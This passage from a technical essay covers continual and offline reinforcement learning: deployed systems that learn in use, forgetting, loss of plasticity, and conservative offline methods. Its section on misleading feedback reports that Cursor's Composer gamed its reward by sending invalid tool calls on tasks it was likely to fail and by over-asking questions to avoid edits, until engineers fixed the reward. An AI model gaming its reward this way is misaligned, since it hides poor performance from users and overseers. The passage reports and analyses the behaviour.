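
where $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $\dot\theta$ the speed of rotation and $A$ the torque. In the rusting version, a damping term $-b_t\dot\theta$ slows the rod, and $b_t$ grows roughly with the square of time, plus some noise. The agent learned through a single unbroken run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers also saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further learning.

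The later frozen copies did as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum but got worse on the rusting one, because a policy learned at low friction doesn't push hard enough once the joint is stiff. The learner stayed close to the best possible performance, and the same pattern appeared over 30 runs.

This comparison isolates the effect of learning, because the frozen policy is a copy of the one that keeps learning. It is also about as favourable to learning as a test can be. The rust is certain to come, the reward is exact and arrives at every step, and a failed swing breaks nothing. Behdin and colleagues note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap. They didn't include a frozen policy trained on many levels of friction, which a robot maker who expected rust would probably try first.

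### Systems in the real world

Frozen policies have controlled stratospheric balloons and the plasma in a tokamak. Behdin and colleagues attribute such successes to environments that were stationary or easy to simulate, or to deployments too short or too local for conditions to drift much. This seems partly right, but the winds around a balloon change all the time. A frozen policy can evidently cope with change if its training covered that kind of change.

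The main evidence on systems that learn in use comes from the companies that run them, so all the results below are self-reported. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, by Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), nearly all of whom worked at Lyft, describes Lyft's matching software. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a tool in the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer, from users' reactions.

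| System | Updates in use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Balloons, tokamak | None | Worked with a frozen policy |
| Lyft | Continuous, in real time | 13% fewer requests without an available driver; over $30 million a year in extra revenue |
| Cursor Tab | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | 21% fewer suggestions; 28% higher acceptance rate |
| Composer | As often as every 5 hours | 2.28% more edits kept; 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies |

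Lyft's software estimates $V(s)$, the amount a free driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. If two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am and earn $300 and $150, the value of that place and time is their average, $225. Every few seconds, the software pairs waiting riders with free drivers. It prefers matches with a high fare and a destination where the driver's prospects are good. After each match, it updates its estimate for the starting point with the same one-step rule that DQN uses, taking the fare as the reward. But Lyft computes the estimate by adding up simple factors such as location and time of day, because it considered a deep network too opaque for such an important system.

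Lyft tested it with *switchback* trials, in which a whole region alternates between the old algorithm and the new one. Giving the new algorithm to half the riders wouldn't have worked, because both halves would share the same drivers. In the simplified schedule that Azagirre and colleagues describe, Lyft picks an algorithm at random for a given hour and runs the other one in the same hour a week later. The real periods had to be longer than four hours, because most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch. Lyft also discarded the data around each switch.

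This design makes it credible that the new algorithm caused the improvement. The revenue figure is less direct because it is an annual estimate from Lyft's internal models. Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a Win-Win-Win* quotes a co-author, Martin, who attributes the gain to better use of the same drivers.

But the old algorithm didn't look ahead. The trials therefore measured the combined effect of planning for future earnings and updating the estimates in real time. A fairer control for continual learning would have used the same kind of estimates, learned from past data and refreshed once a week, as earlier ride-hailing systems did. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a system of this type, with periodic retraining.

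The best sign that the real-time updates matter is a graph from Miami. On New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, the estimated value of a driver rose above the previous week's level, then fell back by the end of the week. Estimates frozen a week earlier would have missed this, though estimates that accounted for public holidays might have caught part of it. The graph doesn't show how much money the adjustment brought in.

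Cursor Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The training method needs data from the current version of the model, which is why Cursor releases new versions so quickly. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement comes from the algorithm. The two-hour cycle is therefore no evidence that programmers' habits change every two hours.

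Cursor's new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changes ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 25, but they would reject 54 instead of 75. Programmers would get about as much useful help with fewer interruptions, which is what the reward encourages. Cursor compared the new model with its predecessor, so the gain could come from the new reward, newer data or the repeated updates. A single round of training with the same reward might have achieved much of it.

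The Composer figures come from an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. The gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. They also don't report how the model would have done after one large update instead of many small ones.

A company could separate the effect of continual learning from that of newer data by randomly assigning its users to a frozen model, a model retrained every month, or a model that updates throughout the day, all with the same reward, and following them for a year. None of the three accounts describes such a trial. Lyft would have to assign whole cities instead of individual users.

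### Feedback that misleads

Premise 3 holds for Lyft and Cursor, which can observe every fare and every keystroke. It is much less certain in a home. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which is surrounded by instruments in the factory but gets only sporadic feedback once someone buys it. A worn sensor can also send false readings, which the agent will then learn from. Behdin and colleagues reply that their position applies only where there is a reliable reward signal. When rewards are rare, the agent can learn a model of the reward and use it to fill the gaps, although they admit that the guarantees for this don't yet extend to history processes.

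This reply doesn't cover many robots, including the kitchen robot for most of its day. It also assumes that someone can tell in advance whether a signal is trustworthy, and Composer shows how difficult that is. Composer reads files and runs commands by sending requests called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative reward by sending invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

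A later problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and without intervention the model would have edited less and less. Cursor's engineers noticed the decline in edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

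Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. That is probably true of a bad edit, which a programmer sees within the hour, but less so of harm that shows up late or falls on someone who gives no feedback. In both of their examples, people repaired the learning process from outside, so these systems depend on human judgement more than the phrase "never stops learning" suggests.

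### The case for a policy that stays put

One clear advantage of a frozen policy is that the version in use is the version people tested. Behdin and colleagues argue that because the world changes anyway, a frozen policy either becomes unsafe or needs human intervention, which carries its own risks. They recommend monitoring the learning agent and keeping a fallback policy ready in case the agent misbehaves.

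They are right that old tests lose their value as the world changes, but the safety case doesn't require freezing a policy forever. Its defenders can monitor the policy, retrain it when its performance declines and test the new version before release. Cursor already runs each Composer checkpoint through its test suites before users get it. Lyft's own team concedes that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself, and an early version of the team's algorithm recommended poor matches in a fair number of cases.

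How fast an agent can safely learn then depends on how fast someone can test it. Cursor can fit its tests into a five-hour cycle because they are computer programs. Suppose the kitchen robot's makers want to be 95% confident that a new policy breaks a glass less than once in 10,000 grips. They would need about 30,000 grips in a row without a breakage, since $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{30{,}000} \approx 0.05$. At a hundred grips a day, one robot would take 300 days. A thousand robots could do it in about seven hours, but if they are already in people's kitchens, families would be using the new policy before its testing is finished.

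## Forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn

An agent that learns continually needs a neural network that can keep learning, but standard networks often can't. In *catastrophic forgetting*, new learning overwrites old learning, so the network loses skills it had. In *loss of plasticity*, the network learns new things more and more slowly, until it hardly learns at all. A constant step size keeps a single estimate adapting to new data indefinitely, but it prevents neither problem in a network with many layers.

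### Either failure without the other

Forgetting and the loss of plasticity, the ability to learn, can occur separately. Suppose the kitchen robot can already handle wine glasses and has to learn a new dishwasher latch. It learns the latch in 20 tries, as quickly as it learned everything else, so its plasticity is intact. But the next evening it crushes a glass, because the weights it adjusted to pull harder also controlled its grip. A second robot has lost plasticity without forgetting. After a year of updates, it still handles every glass and pan correctly but needs 2,000 tries to learn a latch that would once have taken it 20.

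Researchers measure forgetting by testing the network again on an old task. To measure plasticity, they give it the same amount of training on new tasks that are as hard as the earlier ones and see how well it learns them.

Forgetting follows from the way networks learn. If $J_{\text{old}}$ is the expected reward on an old task, and $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ are the directions in which a small change of the weights $\theta$ most improves the old and the new task, then a training step of size $\eta$ on the new task changes the old task's reward by about

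$$J_{\text{old}}(\theta + \eta\, g_{\text{new}}) - J_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx \eta\, \langle g_{\text{old}}, g_{\text{new}} \rangle$$

as Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, write it. When the two directions point against each other, the product is negative, and every step on the latch makes the robot a little worse with glasses. The robot won't notice if it isn't handling any glasses at the time.

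Freezing all the weights would prevent all forgetting, but the robot would learn nothing more. Replacing its network with a randomly initialized one would restore its plasticity but erase its skills. Researchers call this conflict the *stability–plasticity trade-off*, and most remedies fall between the two extremes.

### How a network stops learning

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that only the learner's weights change over time. A new network has small random weights, while an old one starts each task with the weights left by the previous task, so the random weights must have had some useful property that training destroys.

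One such property is that the units respond to their inputs. A common type of unit outputs $\max(0, wx + b)$. If the input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, with $w = 2$ and $b = -0.5$, the unit responds whenever $x$ is above 0.25. If one oversized update then pushes $b$ down to $-3$, $wx + b$ is at most $-1$ and the unit outputs zero for every input. A slight change to $w$ or $b$ would not change the output, so the gradient is zero and training leaves the unit as it is. Researchers call such a unit dead, and use *dormant* for one that is almost inactive.

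Oversized updates are common with Adam, the default optimiser in deep reinforcement learning. Adam divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With standard settings, the first average covers roughly the last 10 steps and the second roughly the last 1,000. If the gradients suddenly grow a hundredfold, the first average adjusts sooner, and after ten steps the update is about 6.5 times its usual size. Dohare and colleagues prevented this by giving both averages the same length, since the square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares.

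Weights also tend to grow during long training. Large weights can make the error surface curve much more sharply in some directions than in others, and training has to use steps small enough to remain stable in the sharpest one. If one direction curves 1,000 times more sharply than another, each stable step removes at most 0.2% of the remaining error in the flatter direction.

The units also become redundant. Researchers measure this by recording a layer's outputs for many inputs as a matrix and calculating its *effective rank*:

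$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the matrix divided by the sum of all of them. Four equally important directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2, so the layer does little more than a single unit could. That may be enough for the current task but is a poor starting point for the next.

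Reinforcement learning adds the problem of overfitting to early experience. Suppose an agent draws 32 random samples at every step from everything it has seen. After 10,000 steps, it has trained on the experience from step 100 about 147 times and on the experience from step 5,000 about 22 times. The early experience comes from when the agent was least skilled. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of Dohare and colleagues' paper, calls the resulting harm to later learning "primacy bias" and suggests that loss of plasticity may explain it.

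It is still unclear which of these changes are causes and which are symptoms. Prakash, He and colleagues find in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that before a network fails on a new task, its error surface has become flat in most of the directions in which it once curved, so gradient descent makes little progress. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that deep networks made only of linear units don't lose plasticity, but such networks can learn only linear functions of their inputs.

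### Ants, digits and two thousand tasks

Dohare and colleagues built their main test from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired its 1,000 categories at random, so one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, a network made 250 training passes over 1,200 images and then classified 200 new ones. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. Well-tuned networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task their accuracy was close to that of a linear network or below it. This happened at every step size the researchers tried. They gave the network a new output layer for each task, so the damage must have been in the earlier layers.

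In a second test, an 18-layer network learned to recognize 100 categories of image, adding five at a time while still training on the old ones. Up to 40 categories, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but by 100 its earlier training had left it 5% less accurate.

To test reinforcement learning, Dohare and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse with each new floor. It also failed when the friction never changed. The ant improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of its network's units had become dormant. Even on a constant floor, the agent's data change as its behaviour changes. The researchers note that both failures contributed,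 since the ant forgot how to walk and then couldn't relearn it.

Performance also deteriorated on the hopper and a two-legged walker. Experiments on these tasks typically stop at 3 million steps, so most published learning curves end before the decline would appear. A kitchen robot acting ten times a second would pass 3 million steps on its fourth day.

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar failure in value-based agents, the family that includes DQN. The agents lost the ability to learn good policies as they cycled through a series of Atari games.

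### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating how each weight affects a network's error. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, adds a slow turnover of units:

1. The algorithm keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer,
$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$
where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights.
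2. It leaves new units alone for a set number of updates, because they start with a score of zero and would otherwise be replaced at once.
3. At a fixed, very low rate, it takes the older unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb the output at first.

In the experiment with 100 categories, this replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates. Continual backpropagation removed the 5% handicap in that experiment and had the best results on the ImageNet pairs. On the 5,000th pair, it reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the images, compared with about 125 for a network starting from scratch. On the constant floor, the ant kept improving throughout the experiment only when the researchers combined continual backpropagation with a slight penalty on large weights. Without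 the penalty, the method's performance depended heavily on the settings.

The method does nothing to prevent forgetting, as Dohare and colleagues say, and it can make forgetting worse because the score reflects only recent use. Suppose the robot has a unit that matters only for the Christmas goose. After 500 updates without use, the unit's score will have fallen below 1% of its earlier value, and the algorithm may replace the unit long before December. A score that covered a longer period would protect this unit, but also many that are no longer useful.

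### Other ways to keep a network plastic

Dohare and colleagues compared several remedies on images of handwritten digits. In each of up to 800 tasks, they shuffled the pixels of all 60,000 images in a new way, and the network saw each image once.

| Method | Dead units | Average weight | Effective rank | Learning over many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | Increase | Grows | Falls | Declines |
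| Penalty on large weights (L2) | Increase | Stops growing | Falls | Declines less |
| L2 plus random noise (Shrink and Perturb) | Fewer | Stops growing | Lower than with ordinary backpropagation | Hardly declines |
| Normalisation | Fewer at first, more later | Not reported | Higher at first, lower later | Better at first, worse later |
| Continual backpropagation | Almost none | Stops growing | Stays high | Doesn't decline |

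Shrink and Perturb preserved plasticity even though its effective rank was lower than ordinary backpropagation's, so low effective rank alone can't explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which switches units off at random, resembled ordinary backpropagation on all three measures but lost more plasticity.

The dead unit from before shows why the L2 penalty isn't enough. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero. If it halves the unit's weight and bias to $w = 1$ and $b = -1.5$, the sum is still negative for every input, so the unit stays dead. A related penalty pulls each weight towards its own initial value instead. Halfway back to its initial values, the unit has $w = 2$ and $b = -1.75$, so it responds again when $x$ is above 0.875. But the initial network contained nothing learned, so a strong pull towards it also weakens what the robot has learned. Strong L2 has a similar drawback,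 as it stopped the ant's collapse only at a strength that kept the ant from walking well.

Normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range. It often speeds up training, but it can hide the growth of weights. If normalisation cancels the scale of a layer's weights, doubling them leaves the output unchanged and halves the gradient. A plain gradient step then changes the weights by only a quarter as much relative to their size. These smaller relative changes may partly explain why normalisation helped early and hurt later.

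The most drastic remedy is to reset the whole network. Nikishin and colleagues found in 2022 that many agents did better with occasional full resets, provided they kept their replay buffer and could retrain on it. PPO keeps very little past data, so after a reset it has to learn almost from scratch. Even with a full buffer, a kitchen robot would be clumsy until it had finished retraining, so it should retrain away from anything it could break.

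### Protecting old skills

*Replay* mixes stored experience from old tasks into the training on new ones, so that updates have to suit both. Its drawback is the storage it needs. If the kitchen robot saves ten camera images a second at 100 kilobytes each, a year of round-the-clock operation takes up about 32 terabytes. Keeping 2% of the images would take about 630 gigabytes.

Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) stores no old experience. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered before:

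$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{old}})^2$$

$F_k$ estimates how strongly the old behaviour depends on weight $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method stores two extra numbers per weight, its old value and its importance, or about 28 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes per number. To see the trade-off in a single weight, suppose its best value is 0 for the old task and 1 for the new task, and the new task's error is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$. The weight then settles at $1/(1 + \lambda F)$, which is halfway to the new value when $\lambda F = 1$ and a tenth of the way when $\lambda F = 9$.

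*Separate modules* give each task its own weights and freeze them after training, so new tasks don't overwrite old ones. But memory use grows without limit as tasks are added, and one task can't benefit from practice on another. A small add-on module for a 7-billion-weight robot model may have 100 million weights. Modules for seventy tasks would take up as much memory as the model itself, and the robot would also need a way to choose the right one.

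Replay works especially well with large pretrained models. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained robot models on a series of simulated tasks by having them imitate demonstrations. In one set of tasks, the success rate of the pretrained model Pi0 on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points without replay. EWC reduced this loss only to 61 points, while replaying 20% of the old data prevented it. With 2%, the pretrained models lost 10 to 20 points and small models trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. A few steps of retraining also restored skills that the large models seemed to have lost, so their weights still held much of what they had "forgotten".

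### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Several studies find that pretrained models forget far less if they learn new tasks by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even by outputting any digit of the same parity. A network trained by imitation has to copy its labels, so it may have to output "8" for a picture of a 4. With reinforcement learning, any even digit earns the reward, so the network can keep the answer it was already most likely to give.

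Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in language models. When they chose labels that required the least possible change, models trained by imitation forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. So the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from learning on the model's own answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion for two families of language models in *Retaining by Doing*. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

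These comparisons mostly involve a single new task. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained robot models on a sequence of simulated tasks without any method to prevent forgetting. On one set of tasks, the final success rate was 81.2%, compared with 85.8% for training on all the tasks at once, and success on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 points on average. Adding EWC lowered the final success rate to 66.1% without reducing forgetting. Forgetting also remained low over a sequence of 30 tasks.

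The result depended on using reinforcement learning, training a small add-on module and merging it into the model, and using a large network. When Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with imitation, scores on earlier tasks fell by 78.7 points. When they updated all the weights instead of just the module, the loss was 40.9 points. With a network of only 12 million weights, the measured loss was 11.4 points, but this understates the damage, because that network's overall success fell from about 67% to 13%.

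*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such results are too favorable because the tests are too familiar to the models. One earlier study used datasets that were two to seven years older than the model, which may have learned similar material in its original training. Luo, Wang and colleagues assembled five tasks released between May and October 2025, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. On these tasks, models trained by standard reinforcement learning did forget catastrophically.

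Many training methods include a penalty on KL divergence from the earlier model, which might seem to prevent this. In Luo, Wang and colleagues' experiments, the penalty slowed new learning without reducing forgetting. They point out that it measures changes on the new task's questions, while forgetting depends on changes on the old ones. They prove that the loss on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

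where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\bar{D}$ the average divergence per token on the old task. For answers of 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of only 0.0001 per token still allows a loss of 22 points. Their own method marks the weights that moved most during each task and penalises later changes to them, which they report reduces forgetting at little extra cost.

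Luo, Zhang and colleagues found much milder forgetting in language and vision models trained on sequences of puzzles that a program can check. Earlier tasks lost 2.47 points on average, probably because the puzzles had a lot in common. In one sequence of ten text tasks, 82% of the task pairs had gradients pointing in broadly the same direction, so practice on one task tended to help the others. Reinforcement learning offers less protection where tasks conflict. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) warns of forgetting when one task rewards short answers and a similar one rewards detailed reasoning. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), a language model gradually lost its ability to follow instructions that its training method relied on, and the score eventually collapsed to zero in every run.

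Although their forgetting was mild, the puzzle models reached only 88% of the score of models trained on all the tasks together. The table shows how several remedies changed the result. The middle columns give the change in final average score, in percentage points, compared with no remedy.

| Remedy | From learning each new task | From keeping old tasks | Final score relative to joint training |
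|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Resetting dormant units (ReDo) | −7.8 | +3.0 | 0.78 |
| Reinitialising weights (FIRE) | −4.0 | −14.5 | 0.29 |
| EWC | +0.4 | +2.7 | 0.87 |
| KL penalty | −5.0 | +5.4 | 0.95 |
| Replay of old questions | +4.9 | −0.9 | 1.03 |

The KL penalty helped the models retain old tasks here, but it reduced new learning by nearly as much. Replay did best, mainly because the models learned new tasks better. It worked only when the current model wrote fresh answers to the old questions. On the text tasks, that raised the final score from 49.9% to 63.3%, while replaying an earlier model's answers lowered it to 47.5%. The resets were harmful, probably because each run lasted only 500 updates, too few for the models to lose much plasticity.

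### Whether scale prevents plasticity loss

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran much longer tests, though with next-word prediction instead of reinforcement learning. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, switching languages every 5 billion tokens. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how fast it learned.

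Learning other languages helped with Vietnamese at first, but every model eventually got worse at it. The smallest declined right after the first round, while one with 83 million weights held out until the seventh. The number of language blocks before the decline followed

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.83}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. A model ten times larger therefore lasts a little under seven times longer. For a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion weights after about 9 trillion. The second figure extrapolates to a model 22 times larger than any they tested. Springer and colleagues had reported in 2025 that billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, which fits the prediction, and found no consistent sign of this in 7-billion-weight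 models at 2 trillion.

The three smallest models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together from the start, so the loss doesn't require abrupt changes of task. Dormant units and growing weights appeared in many of the models but didn't reliably track the decline. In the 12-million-weight model, which had one of the earliest declines, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth round, but learning kept getting worse.

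The reinforcement learning experiments on large models are much too short to settle whether the same thing happens there. Hu and colleagues' longest sequence had 30 tasks, and the ant trained with PPO was still improving after 2 million steps. A kitchen robot updated nightly would go through 365 rounds of training in its first year.

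## Drawing prior knowledge from past data

A network that stays plastic can keep learning for years, but a kitchen robot also has to work acceptably in its first month. At a hundred grips a day, it would make about 3,000 in that month, roughly as many as the hopper had restarts. If it broke a glass in one grip out of ten while it learned, it would break 300 glasses. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that live practice is also expensive in education and dangerous in driving and healthcare. An agent that can't be allowed to fail thousands of times has to start out competent, so it needs knowledge from experience that somebody gathered earlier.

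### Levine's case for reusing data

The roboticist Sergey Levine wants reinforcement learning to reuse data as supervised learning does. Levine (2020) notes in a talk abstract that online methods have to collect their data again for each experiment. This is especially wasteful when researchers try several versions of an algorithm. If each version of a grasping algorithm needed 600,000 attempts, ten versions would need six million, while ten versions of an image classifier can share one set of photographs. In TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning for the real world* (2022), Levine recalls a Google project in which 14 robots collected more than half a million grasps, and says that researchers can't repeat this for every task.

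*Understanding the World Through Action* (Levine, 2021) identifies a second obstacle besides the need for live data: people have to write a reward function for each task. Levine proposes to remove both by combining offline learning with goals that need no human labels. The agent learns a policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ for getting from any state $s$ to any goal state $g$.

If the robot tries to put a cup on a shelf but leaves it on the counter, the recording is still a successful example of putting a cup on the counter. A recording of 500 frames contains 124,750 pairs of an earlier and a later frame, and each pair shows one way to get from one situation to another. Levine imagines a robot that practises reaching such goals when idle. Few owners would want it to practise with their crockery, so it could train on its stored recordings instead.

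Levine argues that an agent able to bring about many different outcomes must have learned how its actions cause them. He concedes that not every task can be described as reaching a goal state. For example, the final arrangement of a kitchen doesn't show whether the robot loaded the dishwasher quietly. His paper argues for the idea without testing it, although he told TechTalks that colleagues had trained a robot to reach a variety of goals using data from another project. Physical Intelligence's RECAP, a more recent system that Levine helped develop, learns from demonstrations and human judgements of success. So far, there is more support for reusing data than for doing without human labels.

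### Why recorded data mislead

A recording contains the outcome of the action the robot took. To improve on the recorded behaviour, a learner has to estimate what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. When the recordings contain no similar action, the network's estimate is a guess.

Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the network estimates their values with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the learner chooses the action with the highest estimate, which averages about 1.54. With 100 untried actions, the highest estimate averages 2.51. A robot arm can move in endlessly many ways, so there are always more actions whose values the network could overestimate.

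Value updates then spread the error. Q-learning moves its estimate for a recorded action towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. With no reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, the action that leads to the ten untried ones gets a value of about $0.99 \times 1.54 = 1.52$, although its true value is also 0. If the network extends this 1.52 to ten untried actions in the earlier state, again with independent errors, the highest estimate there is about 3.06. By the tenth state in such a chain it is 14.7, and it levels off only at about 154. Errors in real networks are partly shared between actions and states, so the exact figures would differ.

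An online agent can correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action and seeing that it earns nothing. An offline learner can't, as *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains. DQN and SAC need replay buffers that keep receiving the results of the agent's latest mistakes. Such algorithms typically fail on a fixed dataset, according to *Efficient Robotic Manipulation Through Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning and Goal-Aware State Information* (2021). Once in use, the policy can also drift into states that the recordings don't contain. Researchers call this mismatch between the recorded situations and those the new policy encounters *distributional shift*.

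Even common actions can mislead a learner if the recordings omit why someone chose them. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) gives the example of a player's health, which influences the data but isn't recorded. Suppose human operators in the kitchen lift light pots with one hand and heavy pots with two, and the robot's sensors don't register weight. One-handed lifts fail 1% of the time and two-handed lifts 20%, because all the two-handed lifts involve heavy pots. A learner would conclude that one hand is better, even if one-handed lifts of heavy pots would fail 60% of the time. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake.

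### Learning to distrust untried actions

The simplest fix is to keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. TD3+BC, for example, adds a term to TD3 that rewards imitating the recorded actions. But if a robot moved at random while recording its data, a policy that matches those data also has to move at random. In his slides, Levine therefore distinguishes matching the recorded distribution from staying within the *data support*, the set of situations and actions that occur in the recordings. A policy that only has to stay within the support may always choose an action that is rare in the recordings.

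*Pessimism* leaves the policy free but lowers its estimates for actions with little data. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations $n$, so a learner can use

$$\hat{Q}(s, a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s, a)}}$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $c = 1$, a grip that averaged 0.5 over 100 trials gets $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, and one that averaged 0.8 over four trials gets $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. The learner prefers the first grip because the second may just have been lucky. An action without any data gets a penalty large enough to rule it out.

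Counting doesn't work with camera images, because no two are identical. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced, gets a similar effect by changing the training objective:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_\beta$ is the recorded behaviour, and $y$ is the usual target. The first term lowers the values of actions the new policy favours and raises those of actions common in the data. If the learner stores a separate value for each state and action, the minimum is

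$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the recordings contain a firm grip 90% of the time and a gentle grip 10% of the time, while the new policy would use the gentle grip 90% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the gentle grip loses $0.1 \times (9 - 1) = 0.8$ and the firm grip gains about 0.09. If the gentle grip occurred only once in a thousand recordings, it would lose about 90. A policy that copied the recordings exactly would receive no penalty.

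Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, CQL's estimate of a policy's value is unlikely to exceed the true value. With more data, a smaller $\alpha$ is enough. Their proof assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the recordings, so it doesn't directly cover actions that nobody ever tries. In their experiments, CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods.

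The penalty applies to good unfamiliar actions as well as bad ones. If the gentle grip is better, CQL still undervalues the new policy by about 0.71 in the example. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested CQL on a simulated walker and cheetah with mixtures of expert and random data, and its performance fell as the share of random data grew. This is a problem for a method meant to learn from whatever data exist, because the penalty for improving on the recorded behaviour grows as that behaviour gets worse. But pessimism can also keep an agent out of danger even when its rewards are wrong, which researchers call the "survival instinct" of offline reinforcement learning.

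Implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, never estimates the value of an untried action during training. It looks for a value close to that of the best recorded action, by choosing $V(s)$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))^2\,\big]$$

over recorded actions, where the weight $w$ is $\tau$ if $Q(s,a)$ is above $V(s)$ and $1 - \tau$ if it is below. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, $\tau = 0.5$ gives the average, 0.5, and $\tau = 0.9$ gives 0.9. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values. It can still do better than any single recording, because it can combine the first half of one with the second half of another. But it has no way to evaluate a grip that nobody recorded.

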